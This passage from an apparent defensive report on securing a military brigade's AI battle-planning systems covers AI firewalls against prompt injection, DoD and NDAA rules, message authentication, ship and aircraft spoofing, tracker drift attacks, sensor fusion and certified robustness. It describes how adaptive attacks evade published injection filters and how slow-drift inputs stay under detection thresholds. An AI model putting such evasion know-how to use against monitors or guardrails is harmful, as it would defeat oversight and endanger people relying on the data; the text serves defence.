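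These products work differently from the firewall in front of the gateway, which can determine with certainty that a message with 4,000 characters in a 12-character field breaks the rule. An AI firewall estimates what a text means, so an attacker can look for wording that it misjudges. Learned filters for network traffic have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which altered traffic evaded a machine-learning intrusion detection system up to 35.7% of the time.

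In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (April 2025), Hackett, Birch and colleagues tested six AI firewalls, including products from Microsoft and Meta, and in some cases evaded detection completely. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, some of them filters of this kind. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. A low success rate for a fixed set of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a product will stop an enemy who can study it.

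Military reports are full of legitimate instructions, such as "stop all traffic on the northern road", which a filter trained on civilian text may also wrongly flag as injections. At Maven's volume of about 6 million pages a day, a filter that wrongly flagged one page in 1,000 would leave staff 6,000 pages to review each day, which would take 100 hours at a minute per page. The brigade handles far less text but has far fewer people to read it.

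An AI firewall would still stop careless attacks and give engineers a record of attempts, so the brigade might reasonably buy one. But the brigade should not rely on it to catch every injection when deciding what the planner is permitted to do. A network rule that prevents the planner from contacting the drones works regardless of the injected text. Neither the firewall nor the network rule would stop a false report that contains no instruction.

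### What the Pentagon's guide asks for

The US Department of Defense's main document on these controls is the *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), which helps programs choose security controls from the government's standard catalogue. The first version appeared in July 2024. The second, dated 14 July 2025, added controls for assessing AI models as well as the computers that host them.

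For models in use, the guide lists most of the measures in the brigade's rules, including boundary protection, blocking by default, control over where information may flow, and input validation, which usually means checking an input's length, range and format. It also lists output filtering. A program that applied all of these competently would block the port scan and the malformed track.

The guide is much less specific about attacks on the models. A separate table lists 23 threats to systems in use, including evasion, model extraction and "chaff data", which is junk sent to influence a model's output. The guide gives one general mitigation for all 23, which is to secure the operating environment with suitable configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. The table doesn't match particular threats to particular controls, and anyone who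 matches them by hand still has several decisions to make.

| Threat | Closest controls in the guide | What the program must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Input validation | How often the detector may fail on altered pictures, and who tests it |
| Model extraction | Monitoring accounts for unusual use | How many queries count as unusual |
| Chaff data | Boundary protection, denial-of-service protection | What to do when the junk comes from a permitted sender |
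| Prompt injection | Input validation, output filtering | What the planner may do if a planted instruction gets through |

Evasion is the largest gap, partly because of how the guide divides responsibility. The officials who authorise a system for use are "not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decision. But an evasion attack looks like poor performance, because the only visible sign is an error, such as a detector missing a tank. Security staff could confirm that every control works, and developers could confirm that the model passes their usual tests, without either group testing it on altered pictures.

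The guide also lists the control for protecting the confidentiality and integrity of transmissions under development, but oddly omits it from the list for systems in use, which is when a battle management system receives its data by radio. That list does include cryptographic protection and session authenticity checks, and the department's general baseline may require the missing control anyway, but a program that used the guide as a checklist could still overlook it.

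DoD does call the guide's tables a starting point and refers readers to MITRE's ATLAS for details of the threats. A document for every military AI system could hardly set an acceptable error rate for one brigade's tank detector, but this leaves a lot of work to individual programs. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office, says the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. It also found that the Pentagon's AI office faces workforce challenges in overseeing responsible use.

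Congress has since ordered more detailed rules. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence law, gave the Pentagon until mid-June 2026 to adopt a department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI. The policy must cover threats including prompt injection, model extraction and model tampering. The list doesn't name evasion by altered inputs, but the law also calls for testing standards to ensure resilience against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", which could include it.

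Section 1513 of the same law orders a security framework for contractors. According to *CMMC for AI?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the section sets no deadline for putting the framework into effect and requires the Pentagon to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing development. A third requirement may do more to counter evasion. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes an assessment framework for the Pentagon's AI models, due by June 2027, that must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. This framework could require developers to measure how well their models perform on altered inputs.

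NIST is also working on overlays, which adapt its standard security controls to AI systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. These could provide the missing links between threats and controls. Until they do, a program office could write its own test for each threat. For evasion, a test team might alter video with full knowledge of the model and the guard's compression settings, and the detector would have to find a stated share of the vehicles in it.

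## Authenticating the sources of data

The firewall let the altered latitude and the perturbed video frame through because both were well-formed and it had no originals to compare them with. Message authentication can expose such changes without the originals. The sender attaches a short number calculated from the message and a secret key, and the receiver uses it to check whether the message changed on the way.

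### Codes and signatures

A message authentication code, or MAC, uses one secret key that the sender and receiver share. The sender puts the key and the message into a function that produces a tag, often 16 bytes long, and sends the tag with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation on the message that arrives and rejects it if the tags differ. An attacker without the key has to guess the tag, and each guess at a 16-byte tag has about one chance in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of being right.

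Anyone who can check a message authentication code can also produce one, because both use the same key. That matters little if only the radar and the gateway hold the key. But if 40 applications hold it to check the radar's tracks, an intruder in any of them can send false tracks that appear to come from the radar.

A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The radar signs its data with a private key that it never shares, and the applications check the signature with a public key that cannot create signatures. The applications also need evidence that the public key belongs to the radar, usually a certificate, which is a statement signed by an authority they already trust.

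Encryption alone does not show whether a message has been altered. With some ciphers, flipping one bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted message, so an attacker who knows which bits hold the latitude can change it without being able to read it. Modern systems therefore often use authenticated encryption, which hides the content and also lets the receiver detect changes.

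### One track message from the radar to the gateway

Real codes use numbers too large to follow by hand, but a small one behaves in much the same way. Suppose the radar's message has three fields: a sequence number of 58, a latitude of 35.300 degrees (written as 35,300) and a stated error of 100 metres. The radar and the gateway share three secret multipliers, 71,204, 8,317 and 46,090, and a secret number to add, 23,555. The radar calculates:

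58 × 71,204 + 35,300 × 8,317 + 100 × 46,090 + 23,555 = 302,352,487

It then divides the result by the prime number 99,991 and keeps the remainder, 79,694, as the tag. The gateway does the same calculation with the fields it receives.

| What arrives with the tag 79,694 | Tag the gateway calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79,694 | Accept |
| Latitude 35.301, about 110 metres further north | 88,011 | Reject |
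| Latitude 35.318, about 2 km further north | 29,418 | Reject |
| Stated error of 50 metres | 74,987 | Reject |

Changing a single field always changes this tag, because 99,991 is prime and the change and the multiplier are both smaller than it, so their product can't be a multiple of it. An attacker who changes several fields without knowing the multipliers has about a one in 100,000 chance that the effects cancel out. The radar must add a new secret number for each message, or the attacker could eventually work out the multipliers by comparing tags.

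The same check works on video. A frame fails it if one pixel value changes from 120 to 121, just as it would if the whole frame were replaced. An adversarial perturbation is hard for an officer to notice because it is small, but the altered frame still fails the check, however well the attacker knows the detector. Authentication is therefore the network protection that defeats perturbation on a link.

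An authentication tag protects a message only between the point where the sender calculates the tag and the point where the receiver checks it. If the drone's transmitter calculates the tag, a small computer between the camera and the transmitter, like the one Wu and colleagues built, can still alter the video before it is tagged. When the gateway converts the radar's message into another format, the original tag no longer matches. The gateway has to sign the new record itself, and should store the original message and tag for investigators.

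### Replayed and delayed messages

An attacker who can't forge a message may still be able to record a real one and resend it. For example, a message reporting a tank on the northern road at dawn will still have a valid authentication tag at noon, when the tank may have moved.

Sequence numbers prevent an attacker from replaying old messages. Once the gateway has accepted message 58, it rejects any other message with that number. Because radio messages can arrive out of order, the gateway might accept any unused number among the latest 64 and reject older ones. The authentication tag has to cover the sequence number, or the attacker could change the number and resend the message.

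A timestamp reveals that an attacker has delayed a message, which a sequence number can't do. If someone on the link blocks messages 59 to 80 for five minutes and then releases them, the numbers are still new and in the right order. If the gateway refuses anything more than 10 seconds old, delay can add at most about 170 metres of error to the reported position of a vehicle moving at 60 km/h. A shorter limit would reduce that error, but would also reject more genuine messages from slow radios.

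Message counters and timestamps can both fail in ordinary use. If a radar restarts and counts from 1 again, it needs a new key. Otherwise, the gateway must either refuse its messages or accept old numbers. Timestamps require clocks that agree, and many machines set their clocks by satellite navigation signals. An attacker who falsifies those signals may be able to make the gateway reject current messages or accept old ones. The brigade can reduce this risk by keeping its own clock and limiting how much a satellite signal can change it at once.

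### False messages with valid tags

*A Review on C3I Systems' Security* (Ahmad, Dharmadasa and colleagues, 2021) describes a battlefield where an attacker has compromised proximity sensors, causing the command system to collect falsified data and issue wrong orders. Authentication would not help, because a compromised sensor would calculate a correct authentication tag for the false reading.

If 50 tablets share one key, an enemy who extracts it from a captured tablet can send reports as any of the 50, and engineers have to replace the key on the other 49. Giving each tablet its own key limits the loss to one tablet. A chip that calculates authentication tags but never releases the key prevents the enemy from copying it, but the enemy can still misuse the captured tablet.

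An enemy can get misleading data past authentication without obtaining a key, for example by placing an inflatable tank where a drone will film it. The drone records the decoy accurately and signs the video, which then passes every authentication check.

### False ships and aircraft

Military data links generally require keys. Link 16, which NATO aircraft and ships use to exchange tracks, encrypts its messages with keys that users load beforehand. Since many users share those keys, a properly decrypted message shows that a member of the network sent it, but doesn't prove which one.

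Civilian tracking systems have to work for everyone, so they don't use cryptographic keys. Ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and aircraft broadcast similar data through ADS-B. A brigade near a coast might want both feeds, but anyone with a suitable transmitter can add false tracks to them.

On 22 November 2026 some ship-tracking websites showed an Iranian oil tanker, the *Khat Shekan*, that analysts think may not exist. By the next day it seemed to have passed the US naval blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz, according to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026). It had no International Maritime Organization number and no record of earlier voyages, and several other tracking services didn't show it. MarineTraffic, which had displayed it, concluded that the signals were false.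 There is no evidence that the track deceived US forces, which could presumably look for the ship by other means.

A Chinese military drone transmitted the registration codes of other aircraft on at least 23 flights beginning in August 2025, according to a Reuters analysis carried by The Jerusalem Post. On one flight it appeared as a British Typhoon fighter, then switched among three other identities in about 20 minutes. On 18 November it was using the identity of a Belarusian cargo plane when the real plane took off near Belarus. UK Defence Journal noted that an aircraft using a Typhoon's code flew at speeds and heights more typical of a surveillance drone.

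The diplomats and analysts Reuters interviewed thought the disguise was unlikely to fully deceive military radars, but said it could waste time in a conflict. China has made a similar accusation against the United States, claiming that US military aircraft had posed as civilian ones at least 100 times in a year, according to an older South China Morning Post report by Liu.

Signatures would make these impersonations much harder. The drone would need the Typhoon's private key, and a nonexistent tanker would have no registered key. Signatures would do little to stop a real ship from broadcasting a false position. At least 12 sanctioned Russian tankers in the Black Sea used identical devices to do this, according to h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026), which summarises an investigation by Lloyd's List Intelligence and University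 College London. Six broadcast two positions at once. On 27 August, the *Pirop* appeared both near the Bosphorus and about 800 km away.

Maritime intelligence specialists think the main aim was to protect the tankers from Ukrainian strikes and Western sanctions. If so, this was an attempt to mislead an armed force, although h.ua gives no example of a strike that failed because of it. gCaptain's *Philippines Accuses Chinese Vessel of Spoofing Location in Northern Waters* (2026) reports that on 28 September the Philippine Coast Guard similarly accused a Chinese research vessel of falsifying its location near the northernmost Philippine islands. In both cases the crew would probably hold the ship's real key and could sign the false position with it.

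### False satellite navigation signals

A ship or drone can also report a false position unintentionally. In satellite navigation spoofing, a transmitter broadcasts counterfeit signals that are stronger than the genuine ones, and the receiver calculates its position from the counterfeit signals.

The clearest recent military case involves Ukrainian drones, which Lithuania says Russian spoofing steers off course and into NATO airspace (Livingstone, 2026, *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*). One drone hit a Latvian oil depot on 7 May 2026, and on 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down another, believed to be Ukrainian, over Estonia. Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters in late May, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of 450 km. These figures come from a government directly affected by the interference, and Livingstone gives no navigation records to show what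 happened to each drone. Still, the incidents are well documented, and spoofing plausibly explains why Ukrainian drones ended up over allied countries.

The problem is much wider than the Baltic. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, analysed AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They looked for areas where groups of ships simultaneously reported impossible movements, such as jumping many kilometres or sailing on land. They found 31 such zones. There was strong evidence of spoofing in 22, and outside reports supported 13 of those.

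In one zone, ships off Israel and Gaza seemed to jump to an airport in Jordan. Raymaker and colleagues think air defences probably caused this, so friendly forces might corrupt a brigade's feeds. AIS data can't show where a transmitter is or who runs it. The method also ignores position errors below 5 km, so it would miss the 2 km shift in the radar example.

If a drone calculates a tank's location from its own position, and that position is wrong by 2 km, the brigade receives a target location that is also wrong by 2 km. This happens even if the video is genuine, the detector correctly identifies the tank and the signature is valid.

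Authenticating the satellite signal addresses this more directly. The US military's encrypted M-code signal requires special receivers and keys. Europe's Galileo satellites now authenticate the navigation data in their free civilian signal, although an attacker who records the genuine signal and rebroadcasts it late may still mislead some receivers. Authentication does not prevent jamming, which can leave the drone without a satellite position. M-code was designed to resist jamming better than older GPS signals, but a strong enough jammer can still block it.

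### Slow radios, old radars and partners

Tags and signatures add bytes to each message, which matters on a slow radio. The table assumes a 40-byte track message and a link that carries 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes, per second.

| Protection | Bytes added | Time to send one track |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.13 seconds |
| Shortened MAC | 4 | 0.15 seconds |
| Full MAC | 16 | 0.19 seconds |
| Ed25519 signature | 64 | 0.35 seconds |
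| ML-DSA-87 signature | 4,627 | 15.6 seconds |

ML-DSA-87 is designed to withstand quantum computers, and NSA has selected it for US national security systems. Signing every track with it would make this link useless. Instead, the radar and the gateway can use signatures once, when they connect, to agree on a shared key, and then protect each track with a MAC. Even the 4-byte tag may be enough, because an attacker guessing tags over the same radio could make about seven attempts a second and would need about 20 years on average to get one false track accepted.

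Getting keys to soldiers may be harder than using them. If the brigade changes its keys at midnight and a company has been out of contact since noon, the gateway will refuse that company's reports just when headquarters most needs them. Accepting the old key for another day solves this, but it also gives an enemy with a captured tablet another day to use it. The brigade could accept the old key for the full day on text reports that staff will read, and for a much shorter period on tracks that the fusion model processes automatically.

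An old radar that can't calculate authentication tags can send its messages through a small device that adds them. The tag then shows only that the message came through the device, so soldiers have to guard the cable between the radar and the device.

Signatures suit coalition partners, because the partner can keep its private key and give the brigade only the public one. But the signature authenticates only the track the partner's headquarters sent, which may come from AIS or from a drone with civilian satellite navigation. Partners may not have the same protected receivers. *BAE Systems to deliver first M-Code GPS User Equipment to Germany* (Strout, 2021) reported that Germany would be the first to receive them under such an agreement and that other agreements were in preparation. The brigade should ask partners to state the original source of each track inside the signed message.

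### Admitting, labelling or refusing a feed

Refusing every unauthenticated feed would discard a lot of true information. Raymaker and colleagues found sustained anomalies in 2,663 vessels, about 0.7% of the total. The proportion can be far higher where there is fighting, and their method misses small errors. Even so, most AIS reports are probably still useful, and a brigade guarding a port would be worse off without them.

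Admitting AIS messages on equal terms with radar data is dangerous. Suppose a coastal radar places a ship 10.0 km away with an error of 0.1 km, while a false AIS message places it 12.0 km away. If the gateway assigns AIS positions an error of 0.01 km, which is reasonable for genuine satellite navigation, the fusion rule described earlier gives the AIS report 100 times the radar's weight. The fused position is then 11.98 km away, almost the same as the false one.

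The brigade can instead label AIS as unauthenticated and have the gateway assign each AIS report an error of 1 km. The fused position is then 10.02 km, only 20 metres from the radar's. The fusion model also has to count all AIS reports of a ship as one source. If it treated 100 repeated false messages as independent, they would match the radar's weight and move the fused position to 11 km.

This adjustment can't help when AIS is the only source. The map should then show the ship with a different symbol, and the brigade could forbid a strike that relies on such a track alone. Software should attach this marking to anything the planner produces from the track, because a language model may leave it out of a summary.

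The gateway should refuse any untagged message from a sender that has a key, rather than label it unauthenticated and admit it. Otherwise, if a radar normally authenticates its tracks, an attacker on the link could alter a track and delete its tag, and the gateway might still admit it. The gateway should also alert the operators, who can radio the radar crew to find out whether the equipment has failed.

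## Checking whether authenticated data are believable

The gateway can use a valid authentication tag to verify who sent a track, but not whether the tank is at the reported position. Software can catch some false tracks by checking whether a vehicle could have moved that way, whether the report fits earlier ones, and whether it matches data from other sensors.

### Physical limits

Suppose the radar reports a tank's position every 10 seconds, and one report puts the tank 2 km from its previous position. The tank would have had to drive at 720 km/h, so the software can reject the report. The same check would have caught the altered latitude that passed the firewall, unless the attacker had falsified the track from its first report, which would leave no jump to detect.

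Limits can cover a vehicle's shape and turning as well as its speed. *LMB Filter Based Tracking Allowing for Multiple Hypotheses* (2020) describes a tracker for road vehicles that discards any match between a measurement and a track that would imply an impossible ratio of length to width, or a turn too fast for the vehicle's speed and steering. The brigade would need separate limits for each type of vehicle. For example, a turning limit written for trucks would reject true reports of tanks turning on the spot.

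An attacker who knows the limits can stay inside them. At 60 km/h, a false track can move 2 km away from the real vehicle in two minutes.

### Comparing a report with the prediction

Tracking software can apply a stricter test by predicting where the vehicle should be when the next report arrives. Many trackers do this with a Kalman filter, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains in two steps. The filter first uses the vehicle's last known speed to move its estimate forward to the present. When a report arrives, the filter shifts the estimate part of the way towards the reported position. The shift is larger when the sensor is more precise and the prediction is less certain.

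Before making that shift, the software can check whether the report is close enough to the prediction to be believable. If errors in the two directions are independent, the score is:

d² = (Δx / σₓ)² + (Δy / σᵧ)²

Here Δx and Δy are the differences between the report and the prediction, and σₓ and σᵧ are the expected errors in those differences, including errors in the sensor and the prediction. For two measurements, a threshold of 9.21 accepts 99% of true reports if the errors follow a bell curve. With an expected error of 100 metres on each axis, the test gives these results.

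| Report's distance from the prediction | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m north | 4 | Accept |
| 200 m north and 200 m east | 8 | Accept |
| 400 m north | 16 | Reject |
| 2 km north | 400 | Reject |

An attacker can therefore get a single report past the test if it is up to about 300 metres off on one axis. Lowering the threshold to 5.99 would cut that distance only to about 245 metres, and the software would then reject 5% of true reports instead of 1%.

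### How a slow drift gets through

The test compares each report with an estimate that earlier reports have shifted. An attacker can exploit this by starting with a small error and increasing it.

Suppose the tank is parked and the filter assumes it will stay there. Each report moves the estimate halfway towards the reported position. An intruder who has broken into the radar adds 50 metres of error to the first report, 100 to the second, 150 to the third, and so on. If we ignore random errors, the filter behaves like this.

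| Report | False error added | Distance from the prediction | Score | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 m | 50 m | 0.25 | 25 m |
| 2 | 100 m | 75 m | 0.56 | 63 m |
| 3 | 150 m | 88 m | 0.77 | 106 m |
| 10 | 500 m | 100 m | 1.0 | 450 m |
| 40 | 2,000 m | 100 m | 1.0 | 1,950 m |

The score never rises above 1, although after less than seven minutes the map shows the tank almost 2 km from its true position. The apparent speed is only 18 km/h, which is within the physical limits, so checking those limits doesn't reveal the false reports either. Random errors would push only about 4% of the false reports over the threshold, compared with 1% of true reports.

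By this point the test helps the attacker, because if another radar reports the tank's true position, that report scores about 380 and the software rejects it. The brigade's tracker should keep rejected reports and alert someone when several of them agree, because the track itself may be wrong.

*Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (2022) describes the same weakness in vehicles that combine satellite navigation with other sensors. Small early errors corrupt the estimate, and the attacker can then add much larger ones without triggering the detector. In *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025), researchers slowly increased an error in a drone's motion sensors. The usual indicator, the difference between predicted and measured values, stayed within normal bounds at first, but a measure of longer-term drift gave a warning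 an average of 6.8 seconds before the drone became visibly unstable.

A tracker can look for drift by averaging the differences over many reports, because random errors tend to cancel out while a steady 100-metre difference doesn't. If the errors are independent, averaging 16 reports reduces the typical random error from 100 metres to 25, so the steady difference stands out. However, collecting 16 reports takes 160 seconds, during which the false position moves 800 metres. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) also found that accumulating evidence over a window delays detection.

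A more patient attacker can do more damage. If the intruder adds 25 metres per report instead of 50, the steady difference is only 50 metres, and 64 reports must be averaged to reveal it equally clearly. By then, the false position has moved 1,600 metres. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) analyses this trade-off for a test that adds up evidence until it crosses a limit. It defines damage as the size of the drift multiplied by the average detection delay, and works out when an attacker can do the most damage while staying hidden.

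Engineers also need to be careful about which differences they average. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that most trackers calculate their health statistics only from reports that passed the test. Leaving out the largest differences makes the statistics look better than they should, even without an attack.

### When several sensors help

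A drift in one sensor is easier to notice if the brigade has another sensor that the attacker doesn't control. Suppose three feeds place a tank 10.0, 10.1 and 12.0 km along a road, and the last is false. The average is 10.7 km, but the median, or middle value, is 10.1 km. The median stays the same even if the attacker changes the false value to 50 km, and no single false value can move it outside the range of the two true ones.

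If two of three feeds are false, the attacker can put the median almost anywhere. The median of 10.0, 12.0 and 12.1 km is 12.0 km. With five feeds, the median can withstand two false ones, but a brigade will seldom have five sensors watching the same tank. With only two feeds, the software can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong.

The feeds also have to be independent. Suppose three feeds travel over separate links, and an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each link. The chance of controlling at least two, and therefore the median, is about 0.7%. If two of the feeds share a link, that chance rises to 5%, and the median is no safer than a single feed.

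A network diagram does not always show what two sources have in common. The radar and the drone may use different radios but get their own positions from the same satellite navigation signals. A partner's track may be the brigade's own radar track, sent back after the brigade shared it. The fusion model should count sources by where each measurement originated, which is another reason to ask partners to include that origin in the signed message.

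### RAND's case for sensor fusion

In the RAND study that tested attacks by adversaries with different levels of knowledge, Zhang and colleagues also considered whether sensor fusion could defeat such attacks. In their scenario, the United States uses cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable enemy vehicle. They argued that a printed pattern that hides the vehicle from a camera would not hide it from the other two sources, and concluded that fusion can reduce the risk from such attacks.

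However, they warned against simple majority voting, citing a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a camera, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) hit a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed. The car's software also changed its label for the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact, and discarded the record of earlier movement each time. Without that record, it couldn't predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path.

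RAND recommends that fusion software keep a model of the objects around it and match each new detection to one of them, whatever the detection's label. For the brigade, this means a track should continue when the detector's label switches from "tank" to "truck". Otherwise, an attacker could erase a vehicle's history just by making its label change repeatedly.

History also helps when an attack works nearly all the time. RAND calculated that if a pattern fooled the detector in 99% of frames, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds in video with 30 frames a second, which would be enough for a tracker to follow it. But the calculation assumes that the attack succeeds or fails independently in each frame, and a vehicle looks almost the same from one frame to the next. If the attack succeeded or failed in all the frames of a given second together, the average wait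 for a detection would be 100 seconds, in which a vehicle at 60 km/h travels about 1.7 km.

RAND did not test a fusion system under attack, so its argument is based on reasoning and the crash investigation. It also left out decoys and attacks delivered through the network, although an intruder in the data layer could alter the results from all three sensors in one place.

### A test at sea

In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, a University of Plymouth team (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) tested fusion under attack, using camera, radar and AIS recordings from an uncrewed boat near Plymouth. The system places all three feeds in one picture, then searches it for ships with three detectors, one for each feed.

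Each detector gives every ship a confidence value between 0 and 1. The system raises or lowers this value by a fixed amount after each of three checks. It looks for the ship in the other feeds, tests whether the positions match, and compares the size stated over AIS with the size of the radar return. An AIS message identifying its sender as an oil tanker would fail the last check if the radar return were the size of a buoy.

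The researchers measured loss, the squared difference between the confidence and the correct score, which is 1 for a real ship and 0 for a nonexistent one. Lower losses are better.

| Attack | Loss without the checks | Loss with the checks | Loss with another defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.12 | Not tested |
| Perturbed picture | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (JPEG compression) |
| Patch aimed at the camera's detector | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (adversarial training) |
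| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | Not tested |
| Three false contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | Not tested |
| Five false contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | Not tested |

The study reports up to 35% lower loss on the perturbed pictures, but an operator would see less improvement than that figure suggests. The detectors' average confidence in nonexistent ships fell only from 0.69 to 0.54, still well above their initial minimum of 0.3 for showing a ship. Plain JPEG compression did better, though its results varied more.

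The table fits the argument about shared links. The patch misled only the camera's detector, and the other feeds exposed it completely. The perturbation was able to target the radar and AIS detectors at once because both examined the same picture. Loss may have risen sharply from one false contact to three for a similar reason, if some of the false AIS and radar contacts happened to support each other, but the paper does not test that explanation.

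The system relies on radar being hard to deceive, an assumption that is less safe in a war than in Plymouth Sound. The attacks also created false ships rather than hiding real ones. A check that lowers confidence whenever sensors disagree might make it easier to hide real targets, since a tank under trees may appear on the drone's infrared camera but not on radar. The brigade should treat disagreement as a reason to look again, not as proof that the contact is false.

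### Training a model on attacks

The sensors may not overlap when the brigade needs them to, so each model's own resistance to altered inputs also matters. In adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues tried on handwritten digits, the model learns from pictures altered by an attack but labeled correctly.

RAND found that a simple form of this worked on radar images. Simulated corner reflectors, metal shapes that appear as bright spots, cut a vehicle detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on vehicles with reflectors brought it back to 56%. Such retraining helps against a trick the defender has already seen, but the enemy may use a different one.

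*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, the most robust model correctly labelled 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model correctly labelled 99.5% of unaltered pictures, so the robust model made about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody was attacking it. On ImageNet's larger photographs, robust models scored 8.5 points lower on average than ordinary models with the same architecture. A brigade that expects few attacks on its video might reasonably prefer the ordinary detector.

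Robustness to one attack is also weak evidence of robustness to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a standard set of attacks that researchers ran on more than 50 defended models. For most of them, the original tests had overstated accuracy under attack by over 10 percentage points. The paper also describes a comparison of 16 models under nine types of attack at 20 strengths, in which the worst attacks reduced accuracy to below random guessing.

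Most of this research involves faint changes to a whole picture, which an enemy outside the network can't easily make. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained object detectors on those changes combined with small, conspicuous patches, and tested a detector on people wearing clothes with patterns designed to hide them from detectors. Its average precision was 60.2% against one type of pattern and 56.4% against another, while an undefended detector scored about zero. Training with patches alone gave poor protection against the clothing. The brigade would need similar tests on vehicles filmed from drones before relying on the method for its own detector.

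### What a certificate guarantees

After adversarial training, a developer can show only that the attacks they tried did not work. Certified robustness mathematically guarantees that no change to a particular input below a certain size can alter the model's answer.

One widely used method is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this label can't change if the alteration is smaller than the radius R:

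R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the amount of noise, p_A is the probability of the most common label, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.25, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, the function gives 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is (0.25/2) × 2.56 = 0.32.

The guarantee works because a small alteration shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. An alteration of 0.32, which is 1.28 times the noise level, can at worst reduce the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.5, the point at which the answer could change.

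The software measures the size of an alteration by squaring the change to each value, adding the squares and taking the square root. A 256-by-256 image with one value per pixel has 65,536 values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker changes every one by 0.1, the alteration's size is 256 × 0.1 = 25.6, or 80 times the certified radius. The StarCraft attack changed a map picture of the same dimensions by that amount. An attacker who altered every pixel could stay within the radius only by changing each by 0.00125 or less, which is smaller than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

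The guarantee is also slow to calculate, because the software estimates the probabilities by running the classifier many times. At 10 milliseconds a run, 1,000 runs take 10 seconds, during which a drone records 300 more frames. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) presents a variant that is nearly ten times faster but still too slow to run on every frame.

The main alternative is a Lipschitz network, built so that its output can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. It can certify a picture in a single run. Smoothing also limits how fast the output can change, but by averaging over noise, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), these two approaches give the best current results for this measure of size.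 In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built Lipschitz networks with up to 2 billion parameters. The table compares results on ImageNet.

| Method | Size of alteration | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, average of 30 models | Each value by up to 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7%, against standard attacks |
| LipNeXt | 0.14 in total | 57.0% | 41.2%, guaranteed |
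| LipNeXt | 1.0 in total | 41.0% | 22.4%, guaranteed |
| Smoothing (2019) | 1.0 in total | 57% | 37%, guaranteed with high probability |

The guaranteed figures cover much smaller alterations than the figure for adversarial training. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 4/255 produces an alteration with a total size of about 6.

Certification is not yet practical for the brigade's detector because, as Li and colleagues note, certified methods for object detectors work only against tiny changes and take a long time to run. It may suit a model with few inputs better. If a classifier took 12 numbers from a track, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 in every number would have a Euclidean size of only about 0.35. But an attacker who controls a track can make much larger changes. A certificate also doesn't show that the original input was true, so it offers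 no protection against decoys.

### What an operator can notice

Many plans rely on a person to catch what the software misses. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions* (Alhajjar, 2022) recommends keeping people in or on the loop because they "can recognize an adversarial attack" and guide the system back to appropriate behaviour. An officer who watches a clip of a civilian truck labelled "tank" can probably recognize the attack. But a track that drifts 5 metres a second looks like any other slow vehicle, and the 3% brightness changes in the TNO pattern are hard to see even in a still picture.

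The officer can check only the detections he or she receives. In RAND's scenario, people can examine only a small share of the feeds, so they review only the vehicles the AI reports and never see those an attack has hidden. An enemy can also use decoys to create so many false detections that the reviewers run out of time or start ignoring the system.

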